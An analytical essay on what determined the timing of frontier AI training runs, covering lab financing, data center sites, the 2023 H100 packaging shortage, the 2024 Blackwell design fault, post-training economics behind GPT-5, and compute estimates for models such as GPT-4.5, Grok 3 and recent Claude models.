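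The evidence on whether labs can borrow what they need is better for the years since 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors lend about $34.5 billion of this to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion. Investors accepted the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

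Money may have limited smaller labs in 2023 even if it did not limit OpenAI in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company of its 2023 size would have found it much harder to borrow tens of billions of dollars, whichever chip was on sale.

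Sites are harder to get quickly. The remaining $15.2 billion of the debt pays for five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI stresses that a site ready for a data center needs a large power connection, permits, equipment and a builder with crews available, as well as land. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack used several developers so that they could build in parallel instead of waiting for one company to find and develop every site.

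A run at a new site can start only when the building, its power connection and the chips are all ready. Getting the chips sooner would bring the run forward if they are the last to arrive, but would make no difference if the site is still waiting for power.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Most of this case concerns obstacles to the larger runs that labs want. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI instead had a good reason to choose a smaller run for GPT-5. It estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT to use less compute in its final training run than its immediate predecessor.

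Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. This made post-training a bargain. Tripling a $2 million budget costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a $200 million budget costs an extra $400 million. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with two ways to reach about the same overall performance:

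| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Smaller model, newer post-training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. The dollar amounts are also illustrative. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less.

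Epoch AI argues that applying the new post-training to GPT-4.5 would have taken OpenAI too long. The new methods needed a lot of testing and specially collected data, and each test is slower and more expensive on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

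Stronger evidence for the value of post-training came out in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed both companies' figures. A Chinese news report on the article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

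| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at predicting text and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, so nearly all of its gain must have come after pretraining. In its spending breakdown, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. If that is roughly right, OpenAI got more than twice the improvement with a small fraction of the compute of a larger pretraining run.

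This is good evidence that OpenAI had a reason to choose a smaller run, but weaker evidence that chips didn't matter, because the choice depended on how much compute the company had. Epoch AI itself says that post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. Nesov's argument about memory also supports the view that chips mattered. If OpenAI had had plenty of Blackwell racks in early 2025, it might have post-trained the larger model.

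Labs also could not keep scaling up post-training this cheaply for long. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million in spending becomes $2 billion after a year. Once post-training costs as much as pretraining, a lab can't triple its post-training spending without a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected growth in training compute to resume and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It also gave reasons this might not happen, including shortages of good pretraining data and of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

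According to 凤凰网, the independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. This fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because either larger runs or better training methods would lower the loss.

### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 are the strongest evidence that a lab can advance the frontier without an enormous run. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP each, including post-training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used considerably less than that amount. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating frontier models.

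The hardware formula gives the number of H100s that could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization:

10^26 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 29,000

Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, so this measures size and doesn't describe its actual cluster. But it shows that such runs did not need Blackwell. By Nesov's estimate, the largest H100 clusters were already about that size before 2024. Renting 29,000 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. About 93,000 A100s could also have handled such a run.

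If a lab could have done a run of this size two years earlier, the hardware for the final run can't explain why these models appeared in 2026. Kaplan instead attributes most of the growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. New chips could therefore speed up AI progress a good deal without making any single run larger. A lab that uses 100,000 Blackwell GPUs to test ideas may find a method that saves more compute than a larger run would have added. In that case the chips would affect when better models appear but not when the largest runs happen.

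The main reply from the chip side is that Anthropic said "most", not "all", so its statement may leave out the largest runs. Nesov made this point in December 2026, replying to a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, who saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov thought the statement probably covered Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more.

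He also had to revise his own numbers. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. His new guess is about 25,000 H100s' worth. To get there he changed the number format to BF16, reduced the parameters in use from 650 billion to 450 billion, and halved the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. With those values, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives

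6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

which is below the limit that Anthropic disclosed. The old guess was about four times as high in FLOP, though only twice as high in chips, because FP8 doubles an H100's speed. This was a rare chance to check a size that Nesov had inferred from prices and hardware, and the error was large enough that his other estimates deserve wide margins too.

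With that caution, Nesov suggests that Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16. About 88,000 H100s could do that in 100 days at 40% utilization, so even this run would have fitted on one of the 100,000-H100 systems of 2024. For Anthropic's next, bigger model he guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take about 440,000 H100s or 174,000 Blackwell GPUs. The newer chips make a large practical difference only at that scale. Nesov also guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 make compute about three times as effective, which would be a bigger gain than the 2.5-fold speedup from the H100 to Blackwell.

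Lab policy partly determines the timing of that next run. On 30 November 2026, according to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is short compared with the time between chip generations.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Much of the disagreement comes down to three cruxes:

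1. **Were runs ready and short only of chips?** If chip generations set the dates, there should be labs that had the money, a powered building and a planned model, and were waiting for a delivery. Their runs should have started soon after it came. Finished buildings without chips would support this view, and chips waiting for electricity would count against it. It would also count against it if labs had enough chips for a larger run and used them for experiments or for serving users.

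2. **Did the largest runs grow once the new chips arrived?** A chip that had been holding labs back should lead to much larger runs within a year or so of volume supply, after allowing for installation and immature software. If the real limit was the number of chips a lab could spare, runs should grow more gradually, along with the whole fleet. If labs preferred to spend on post-training, final runs might hardly grow at all until that became expensive too.

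3. **Did labs that use other chips move at other times?** A lab that trains on Google's TPUs doesn't have to wait for Blackwell. If Nvidia's schedule was decisive, such labs should have been able to start larger runs while Nvidia's customers were waiting. If everyone scaled up at about the same time, a common cause such as money, electricity or competition becomes more likely. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because rival chips have their own release dates and can run into some of the same shortages of parts.

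## The H100 shortage of 2023 and the runs that followed

The H100 allows a fairly direct test of the first crux, whether labs had larger runs ready and lacked only the chips. For about a year Nvidia could not make enough H100s, and buyers complained about it in public. It took roughly two and a half years to get from the announcement to the first clusters of 100,000:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2022 | Nvidia announces the H100 |
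| Late 2022 | First systems due, with the slower plug-in card |
| 13 March 2023 | Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, opens a preview |
| 21 March 2023 | Oracle offers limited access; Amazon promises a preview within weeks |
| 10 May 2023 | Google's cloud service starts a private preview |
| July 2023 | H100s sold out until 2024 |
| May to September 2024 (estimate) | OpenAI trains GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s |
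| July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3 405B, trained on about 16,000 H100s |
| September 2024 | Elon Musk announces that xAI's 100,000-H100 cluster is running |

The cloud companies' dates come from *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a blog post that draws partly on unnamed executives at cloud companies. A preview gave selected customers a small number of chips, so even a year after the announcement nobody could rent enough for a frontier run. By then demand had also grown, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, just as the first H100s were reaching customers. Companies that had never trained a language model now wanted thousands of GPUs.

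### From wafer to working cluster

An H100 starts as a pattern etched into a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI processors. This step did not limit H100 supply in 2023. Phones and PCs were selling badly, and *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported that the TSMC lines for this class of chip were running at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers long before it could use them, and TSMC stored them almost finished.

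The processor then needs memory. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and each stack holds 16 gigabytes in layers of memory chips joined by vertical wires. The stacks are difficult to make, and HBM was scarce, though supply was growing. SK Hynix had more than 95% of the market for HBM3, the version in most H100s. Samsung hoped to start shipping HBM3 in the second half of 2023, and Micron was further behind.

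The tightest step in production was joining the processor to its memory. Each memory stack has 1,024 data connections, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring, and fixes that to a base that plugs into the server. It calls this method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The H100 uses the original version, while Blackwell needed a newer one, CoWoS-L. Almost every leading AI accelerator, including Google's and AMD's, went through the CoWoS lines. Few other products did, so weak phone sales freed no CoWoS capacity. According to Patel and colleagues, AI chips had already used all the spare capacity by the first quarter of 2023. SemiAnalysis later reported that Nvidia had bought most of TSMC's CoWoS supply and gone to another packaging company, Amkor, for more.

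On an earnings call on 20 July 2023, TSMC (2023) told investors that it had no problem making the processors but that CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected some relief toward the end of 2024 and planned to double capacity that year. In September the chairman, Mark Liu, was less optimistic. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*, quotes him as saying that TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs and would need another year and a half to catch up. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that he attributed the shortage to a sudden threefold increase in demand.

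Estimates of packaging capacity were rough. TechPowerUp (2023) reported a forecast of 12,000 a month by the end of the year, or 144,000 annually. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) gave a range of 150,000 to 300,000 a year, more than 20% short of demand. Both estimates must be for wafers rather than finished chips, since Nvidia alone was aiming to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. TSMC had opened a packaging plant in June bigger than all its others combined, but most of the building still had to be equipped.

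TSMC was meeting 80% of demand. If it had spread the shortfall evenly, an order due over six months would have taken only seven and a half. But the shortfall was uneven, so some buyers waited longer, and finished H100s still had to be installed in servers and networked.

Labs wanted servers with eight H100s linked by NVLink. Pascal found that the waits for these were very long, while servers with four were easy to get. A startup that ordered 5,000 GPUs in August 2023 might have been able to use 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. Most labs also wanted InfiniBand, Nvidia's fast network for connecting servers, which Amazon and Google had been slow to adopt. So a cloud company could have H100s available to rent that a lab did not want for a large training run.

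The network gets harder to build as a cluster grows. Connecting every GPU to every other at full speed would be far too expensive, so engineers divide the cluster into islands with slower links between them. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs in eight islands, where the links between islands had a seventh of the capacity of those within an island. In one common layout for a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, the first layer of connections alone needed 98,304 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light. Technicians had to run cables of up to 50 meters to switches in other racks. This work takes time after the chips arrive, no matter how quickly TSMC packages them.

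### Who got the H100s

Nvidia didn't publish its allocations. Pascal's figures for August 2023 are guesses, and he says so, but they show how many companies were competing:

| Company | H100s held or booked | H100s it might want |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | rented from Microsoft | 50,000 |
| Microsoft Azure | 10,000 to 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Google Cloud | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| CoreWeave | 35,000 to 40,000 booked | part of 100,000 for all the smaller clouds |
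| Meta | no estimate | 25,000, or 100,000 and up |
| Inflection AI | more than 3,500 | 22,000 |
| Anthropic, Mistral, Character, Helsing | no estimate | 10,000 each |

Pascal puts total demand at 432,000 H100s, including demand from buyers not in the table. That total uses the higher figure for Meta; the lower one gives 357,000. Both totals count some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the lab renting from it. Either one is about three months' output at the rate Nvidia was working toward. Nvidia could probably have supplied a single lab with 100,000 H100s sometime in 2023 if it had made nearly everyone else wait.

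Nvidia spread its H100s out among buyers. By Pascal's account, it wanted to know who would end up using the chips and preferred well-known startups, some of which it had invested in. Pascal speculates that Nvidia also favored clouds that were not designing rival chips, which may be why CoreWeave, a much smaller company, had more H100s than Google's cloud. Buyers made the shortage worse by ordering early because they feared the chips would run out. According to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, Nvidia executive Charlie Boyle played down the idea of a shortage and said that cloud providers had presold much of their capacity. That distinction made little practical difference to a startup that needed thousands of chips. H100s that had cost about $33,000 were selling second-hand for $40,000 to $51,000.

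OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we're so short on GPUs the less people use our products the better", but nearly all the delays he described were to products: longer inputs, images, customized models and reserved capacity for business customers. Asked to choose, he said OpenAI would rather have more computing power for serving users than for training, though it was short of both. In May 2023 he also said that the company was not yet training GPT-5. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's chips, added GPUs to the risks listed in its annual report, as VentureBeat noted, and an anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft's own staff had to queue for them.

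Even specialists found it hard to predict how long the shortage would last. At the beginning of July 2023, Patel and colleagues expected H100s to remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024. Three weeks later, in a second article on the supply chain, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) expected GPU shortages to continue through the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that new demand had used up the supply again by March 2026, when the H100 was four years old, and that the price of renting one on a one-year contract had risen to $2.35 an hour, from $1.70 in October 2025.

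### What an early H100 was worth

Labs that did get H100s in 2023 gained less than the specifications suggest. The H100's peak BF16 throughput is 3.2 times the A100's, but Pascal reports a measured speedup of about 2.3 times for 16-bit training. Utilization on the H100 was therefore only about 72% of utilization on the A100.

The H100 was also expensive. A researcher quoted by Pascal put its cost at 1.5 to 2 times that of an A100. With a 2.3-fold speedup, a dollar spent on H100s bought between 1.15 and 1.5 times as much training as a dollar spent on A100s. One cloud executive thought the two chips were about even in value. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also called the improvement per dollar poor and blamed most of the price increase on Nvidia's margins. They found that A100s at the low prices of late 2022 had been the better buy for serving models.

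They added that this hardly mattered, because the industry most wanted training speed. The packaging bottleneck is another reason. A100s also need CoWoS, and each takes up about as much of a packaging line as an H100, so ordering more A100s would have used the same scarce capacity for less than half the speed. The earlier argument that a lab can make up for slower chips by buying more of them is therefore weak for 2023, at least for chips that had not yet been made.

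Under the waiting rule, with an actual speedup of 2.3, a lab that already owned A100s could wait up to 57 days for H100s without delaying the end of a run that would take 100 days on A100s, and up to 206 days for one that would take a year. The wait for a large H100 order was around 120 to 180 days, so ordering and waiting saved time only for runs that would have taken at least seven to ten months on the A100s.

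Software later closed much of the gap. In a benchmark on only 128 H100s, Patel and Nishball saw BF16 utilization rise from 34% to 54% over 2024. Nvidia's engineers had written programs that combine several steps of the arithmetic, and had reduced the share of each chip busy with communication. FP8 utilization rose less, from 29.5% to 39.5%. At the BF16 rates, 63,000 H100s in December would do as much work as 100,000 in January.

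Frontier runs probably gained less than that. In the same tests, Llama 3 405B reached 54% on 2,304 H100s, but Meta had reached 41% on 16,000, with older software and many more parts that could fail. The trend still helped labs whose chips came a few months late recover part of the lost time, since a 100-day run at 34% takes 63 days at 54%.

### Llama 3 405B, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3

Meta's run is the smallest and best documented of the three. Llama 3 405B used only about 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4. GPU utilization fell from 41% to 38% in a later stage, when Meta trained the model on much longer pieces of text and the GPUs had to exchange more data.

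GPT-4.5, known inside OpenAI as Orion according to Fortune (2025), was a much bigger step. OpenAI hasn't said how many chips it used. Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. It relied partly on satellite images of the site and gives no total in FLOP, but the hardware formula does. With the geometric mean of each range and an assumed 40% utilization in BF16:

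63,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (122 × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 12 times GPT-4's compute. Using the low end of both ranges gives 1.2 × 10^26, and using the high end of both gives 5.7 × 10^26. The middle value is consistent with what Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which was that the model was at the "next order of magnitude". It is also consistent with the staff's account of having to train across several clusters, in which case a single site in Arizona would be only part of the hardware used.

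Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, said that the company's Grok 2 model had used about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 would need 100,000 (TweakTown, *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*). After pretraining ended, he said Grok 3 had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that the run took place on xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis (*Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). With five times as many chips, a tenfold increase in compute requires a run about twice as long or better utilization.

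xAI put up Colossus in 122 days, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). It saved time by moving into an old Electrolux appliance factory instead of constructing a building, and by bringing in temporary generators, with Tesla batteries to even out the surges in demand, as R&D World describes. Power was still short. In August 2024 the local utilities were still discussing xAI's request for 150 megawatts. When Musk announced in early September that all 100,000 H100s were up and running, two people familiar with xAI's chip orders and power capacity believed that fewer than half were, largely because of power or networking equipment.

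This makes Grok 3's size uncertain too. Between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization would give 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. In its count of models above various compute thresholds, Epoch AI lists Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimates at more than 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 probably also exceeded that threshold, but OpenAI released it later the same month.

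| Run | H100s | Estimated FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 (estimate) | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | 6 to 26 times |
| Grok 3 | up to 100,000 | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^26 | 8 to 16 times |

Only the first row rests on figures that the developer published.

### Which runs were waiting for chips?

The H100 shortage probably didn't delay Llama 3 405B for long, because Meta could have trained it on A100s. According to Pascal, Meta had about 21,000 of them. At 40% utilization, training on all of them would have taken about 160 days, compared with 65 on the H100s. This option was unattractive, because Meta would have had to link machines that were probably in separate clusters and take them away from all its other work. But if Meta had had the model and data ready in 2023 and badly wanted to start, it could have,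 which limits how much of the timing the shortage can explain.

Inflection AI looks more like a lab held up by chip deliveries. It had raised $1.3 billion, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expected to have 22,000 H100s running by December 2023. A 100-day run on the 3,500 H100s it used for an earlier model comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, while the same run on 22,000 comes to 7.5 × 10^25. Inflection therefore had to wait until the end of the year for a run larger than GPT-4's. It never released a model of that size, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024.

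GPT-4.5 is the most important case, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI planned the model around a new cluster, and Epoch AI estimates that the run began in May 2024, about when Patel and colleagues had expected the shortage to ease. According to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, the model's knowledge ends in October 2023, seven months before the estimated start. That gap is consistent with OpenAI having its data ready and waiting for machines, but a lab may also stop collecting early to clean the data and test it on smaller models.

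In the talk that Deciphr summarized, on the other hand, a member of OpenAI's staff said the team had worked on the project for about a year before starting the run. The joint design of the model and the computer system began six to nine months before the start. If that design work was the only part OpenAI couldn't shorten, getting the cluster earlier would have brought the run forward by three to six months. The delay could have been longer if the shortage also slowed the team's earlier large test runs. It could just as well have been close to zero if the preparation took a full year and the cluster was ready when OpenAI was.

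Reporting on the project's troubles supports the shorter delay. Microsoft had expected Orion around the middle of 2024, according to Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had by then made at least two large runs, each lasting months, and neither was as good as researchers had hoped. The Journal article, *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), puts the cost of each at about half a billion dollars and names a lack of good training data as one of the main obstacles. At $2 per H100-hour, the run in the calculation above would have cost around $370 million, so these attempts were apparently of similar size. If OpenAI could make two runs of that size, it wasn't mainly waiting for chips. It's unclear, though, how the reported attempts correspond to Epoch AI's dates, and the abandoned one may have been smaller than its cost suggests.

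The chips also existed before OpenAI could use them together. By outside estimates, Microsoft had more than 150,000 H100s at the end of 2023, while the largest training cluster anywhere probably had about 30,000. Microsoft had spread its chips over many sites and was renting them to customers or using them for its own products. Putting 60,000 or more in one place would have required a building with around 90 megawatts of power, and such sites were scarce. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) list construction times, permits and power among the limits on large clusters in September 2024, and no longer describe packaging as the main problem. We can't tell how much of OpenAI's wait was for Microsoft's builders and how much was for Nvidia without the delivery and completion dates for Goodyear, which neither company has published.

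The shortage's effect is easiest to judge for Grok 3. xAI, a new company, turned an empty factory into the world's largest announced cluster within months, so by mid-2024 a determined buyer could get 100,000 H100s. Electricity took longer to get. A faster supply of chips in 2023 would have helped xAI little, since it had no site to put them in and no model ready for them.

The 2023 shortage therefore delayed the largest runs by a few months at most. The H100 affected their timing more than the shortage did. Without it, a run like GPT-4.5's would have required about 200,000 A100s at the same utilization, eight to ten times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. TSMC would have had to package every new A100 when its packaging lines were fullest.

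## The Blackwell design fault and the delay of 2024

In 2023 TSMC could not package enough of Nvidia's working chips, but in 2024 the problem was the next chip itself, Blackwell. Nvidia had promised Blackwell products for later that year, but by August a design mistake was ruining too many of the parts, and news reports put the delay at three months or more. Nvidia has since admitted the mistake but has never confirmed the usual explanation, which involves how Blackwell's pieces fit together.

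### Two dies in one package

A die is the piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that holds a chip's circuits. The H100's processor is a single die close to the largest that TSMC can make, because the machines that print circuits onto a wafer can only expose a limited area at once. To make Blackwell much more powerful than the H100, Nvidia put two dies of about that size side by side and made them work as one GPU. The connection between them carries 10 terabytes a second, more than five times what a Blackwell GPU exchanges with other GPUs over NVLink.

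This larger package needed a different base. The H100's version of CoWoS, called CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) write in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* that because silicon is brittle, a thin slab becomes harder to handle and more expensive as it grows. They put the practical limit at about 3.5 times the area a lithography machine can expose at once, the size TSMC had reached for AMD's MI300 accelerator.

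CoWoS-L replaces the slab with a layer of organic material, a kind of plastic with metal wiring in it. This layer is less brittle, but its wiring is too coarse for the fastest connections. TSMC therefore embeds small pieces of silicon, called bridges, where the wiring must be densest, especially between the two processor dies. Blackwell was the first chip to use CoWoS-L in high volume, and Nvidia and TSMC planned to increase production to more than a million chips a quarter.

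### Why such a package can warp

Most materials expand when heated, but by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and a typical organic packaging material by around 15 millionths. TSMC joins the parts with solder at over 200°C, and the joints harden while the parts are still hot. As the package cools by 200 degrees, a piece of silicon 50 millimeters long shrinks by about 0.03 millimeters, while the same length of organic material would shrink by 0.15 if it were free to. The solder holds them together, so the package bends, like the bonded metal strips in an old thermostat.

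A tenth of a millimeter of bending matters because the finest contacts are only a few hundredths of a millimeter apart. Bending can crack a joint or pull it open, and the bridge between the dies leaves little room for error. The package also heats and cools whenever the chip's workload changes, which strains the joints further. CoWoS-S has less of this strain near the processor because the slab and the dies are both silicon and expand together. In CoWoS-L, the dies, bridges, organic layer and board can all pull against one another.

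Patel and colleagues listed this mismatch as one cause of the problem. They also reported rumors that the bridges, the top few layers of wiring on the Blackwell die, and the pattern of contacts on its surface needed a redesign. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also named warping as a key challenge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay*, nobody has officially confirmed the heat explanation.

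### Changing a mask

Nvidia does confirm that it changed a mask. TSMC builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. For each layer, a machine shines light onto the wafer through a photomask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. To correct a mistake, engineers redraw the pattern, check it, order a new mask, run wafers through the factory and test the chips.

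The time a fix takes depends mostly on which layer is wrong. A mistake in the transistors means starting again with blank wafers, and an advanced chip usually spends three months or more in the factory. A mistake in the top wiring is quicker to fix, because TSMC can take wafers with finished lower layers and print only the new top layers. The rumored redesign was of the quicker kind. It would also be consistent with both versions of the story, since moving the contacts to suit a new bridge would require new masks for the top of the die.

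Judging by Blackwell's dates, the whole repair took at least four and a half months. Patel and colleagues cut their estimates of Blackwell volumes on 22 July 2024. On 28 August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the mask change was complete, according to Fierce Sensors. TrendForce (2024) cited a report that the corrected GPUs would enter mass production in late October, and the first servers followed in early December. Not all of this time was delay, because Nvidia would have needed some of it for production and assembly anyway.

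### The reports of August 2024

In May 2024 Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that "Blackwell is in full production", and Huang expected a lot of Blackwell revenue that year, as Fortune (2024) reported. But by the end of July, Nvidia had shipped only samples to customers.

The technology news site The Information broke the story on Friday, 2 August, citing two unnamed people who helped make the chip and its servers. It reported that a flaw had come to light "unusually late" in production. The Edge Malaysia (2024) relayed that Nvidia had told Microsoft about the delay that week and that large shipments were not expected until the first quarter of 2025. *Nvidia’s AI Chip Faces Production Delay Due to a Design Flaw* (Ong, 2024) adds that Nvidia was going through another set of test runs with TSMC.

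Patel and colleagues published their account two days later, and CRN's *Nvidia Delays Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs Due To Design Issues* gives their revised dates. The B200, the version for ordinary servers, moved from the third quarter of 2024 to the fourth, and the GB200 from the fourth quarter to the first quarter of 2025. Patel and colleagues thought the fault would reduce the number of chips more than it would delay the first ones. An Nvidia spokesperson did not comment directly on the reports, saying only that production was on track to increase in the second half of the year.

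A shortage of CoWoS-L packaging lines also held Blackwell back, so some of the shortfall would have happened even without the design fault. TSMC had spent two years building lines for CoWoS-S. It was now building a new plant and converting part of an old one, and Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make supply uneven.

### Fewer ordinary servers, more racks

Nvidia had too few good packages for all its planned products, so it had to choose which to make. Patel and colleagues reported that it would put nearly all of the packages into GB200 racks, and that the eight-GPU server boards with the B100 and B200 were "effectively now being cancelled outside of some initial lower volumes".

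They expected Nvidia to fill the gap with a cheaper GPU called the B200A, with one die and four stacks of memory instead of two dies and eight stacks. A single die needs no bridge to a second one, so TSMC or other companies such as Amkor could package it with the older CoWoS-S. But the B200A would have only 144 gigabytes of memory, and would read it more slowly than the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia also planned an air-cooled rack of 36 single-die GPUs and hoped to ship it within six months of starting the design.

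Nvidia's decision to put its scarce Blackwell chips into racks first could have mattered more for large training runs than the fault itself. A GB200 rack needs liquid cooling and draws about 125 kilowatts, while most data centers provided 12 to 20 kilowatts per rack. A lab in a hurry might have preferred Blackwell GPUs in ordinary servers, which it already knew how to install. The decision made those servers harder to get and pushed more customers toward racks that most data centers could not yet house. Nvidia might have favored the racks even without the fault, since they were better for very large models.

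The forecast of a near-cancellation was probably too strong, since SemiAnalysis still compared the eight-GPU B200 board with its successor in a later article.

Labs that needed chips in late 2024 could still buy the previous generation instead of the Blackwell chips they had planned for. Some of Nvidia's partners offered liquid-cooled H200s to people asking about the B200, and Nvidia expected to ship more H100s and H200s in the second half of its financial year.

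### What Nvidia confirmed

In its filing of 28 August 2024, Nvidia reported that it had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield", meaning the share of parts that work. It had also set money aside for low-yielding Blackwell material. That charge and a larger share of new products were the main reasons its gross margin fell from 78.4% to 75.1% of revenue. On revenue of $30 billion, that fall was worth about $1 billion, so the charge was probably smaller. Nvidia expected Blackwell production to increase in its fourth quarter and bring in several billion dollars.

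Nvidia's fiscal fourth quarter ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, so a GPU shipped in mid-January would meet the company's forecast but miss the promise of products in 2024. Fortune (2024) treated the forecast as consistent with the earlier plan to ship in the second half of the year, though late in that period.

On the earnings call that day, an analyst asked whether Nvidia had also changed the packaging. Huang addressed only the mask, which he said had required no functional changes (Nvidia, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). He neither confirmed nor denied a problem with the bridges.

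Huang was more frank on 23 October, when he told a press conference that Blackwell had a design flaw, that the chip worked but its yield was low, and that Nvidia alone was responsible, according to Hsiao's *Nvidia takes full Blackwell delay accountability*. He dismissed rumors of a quarrel with TSMC and credited it with helping to restore production quickly. HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed* reported that he also said a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all going into production at the same time. A rack cannot ship without all seven, so a problem with any of them could have caused a delay.

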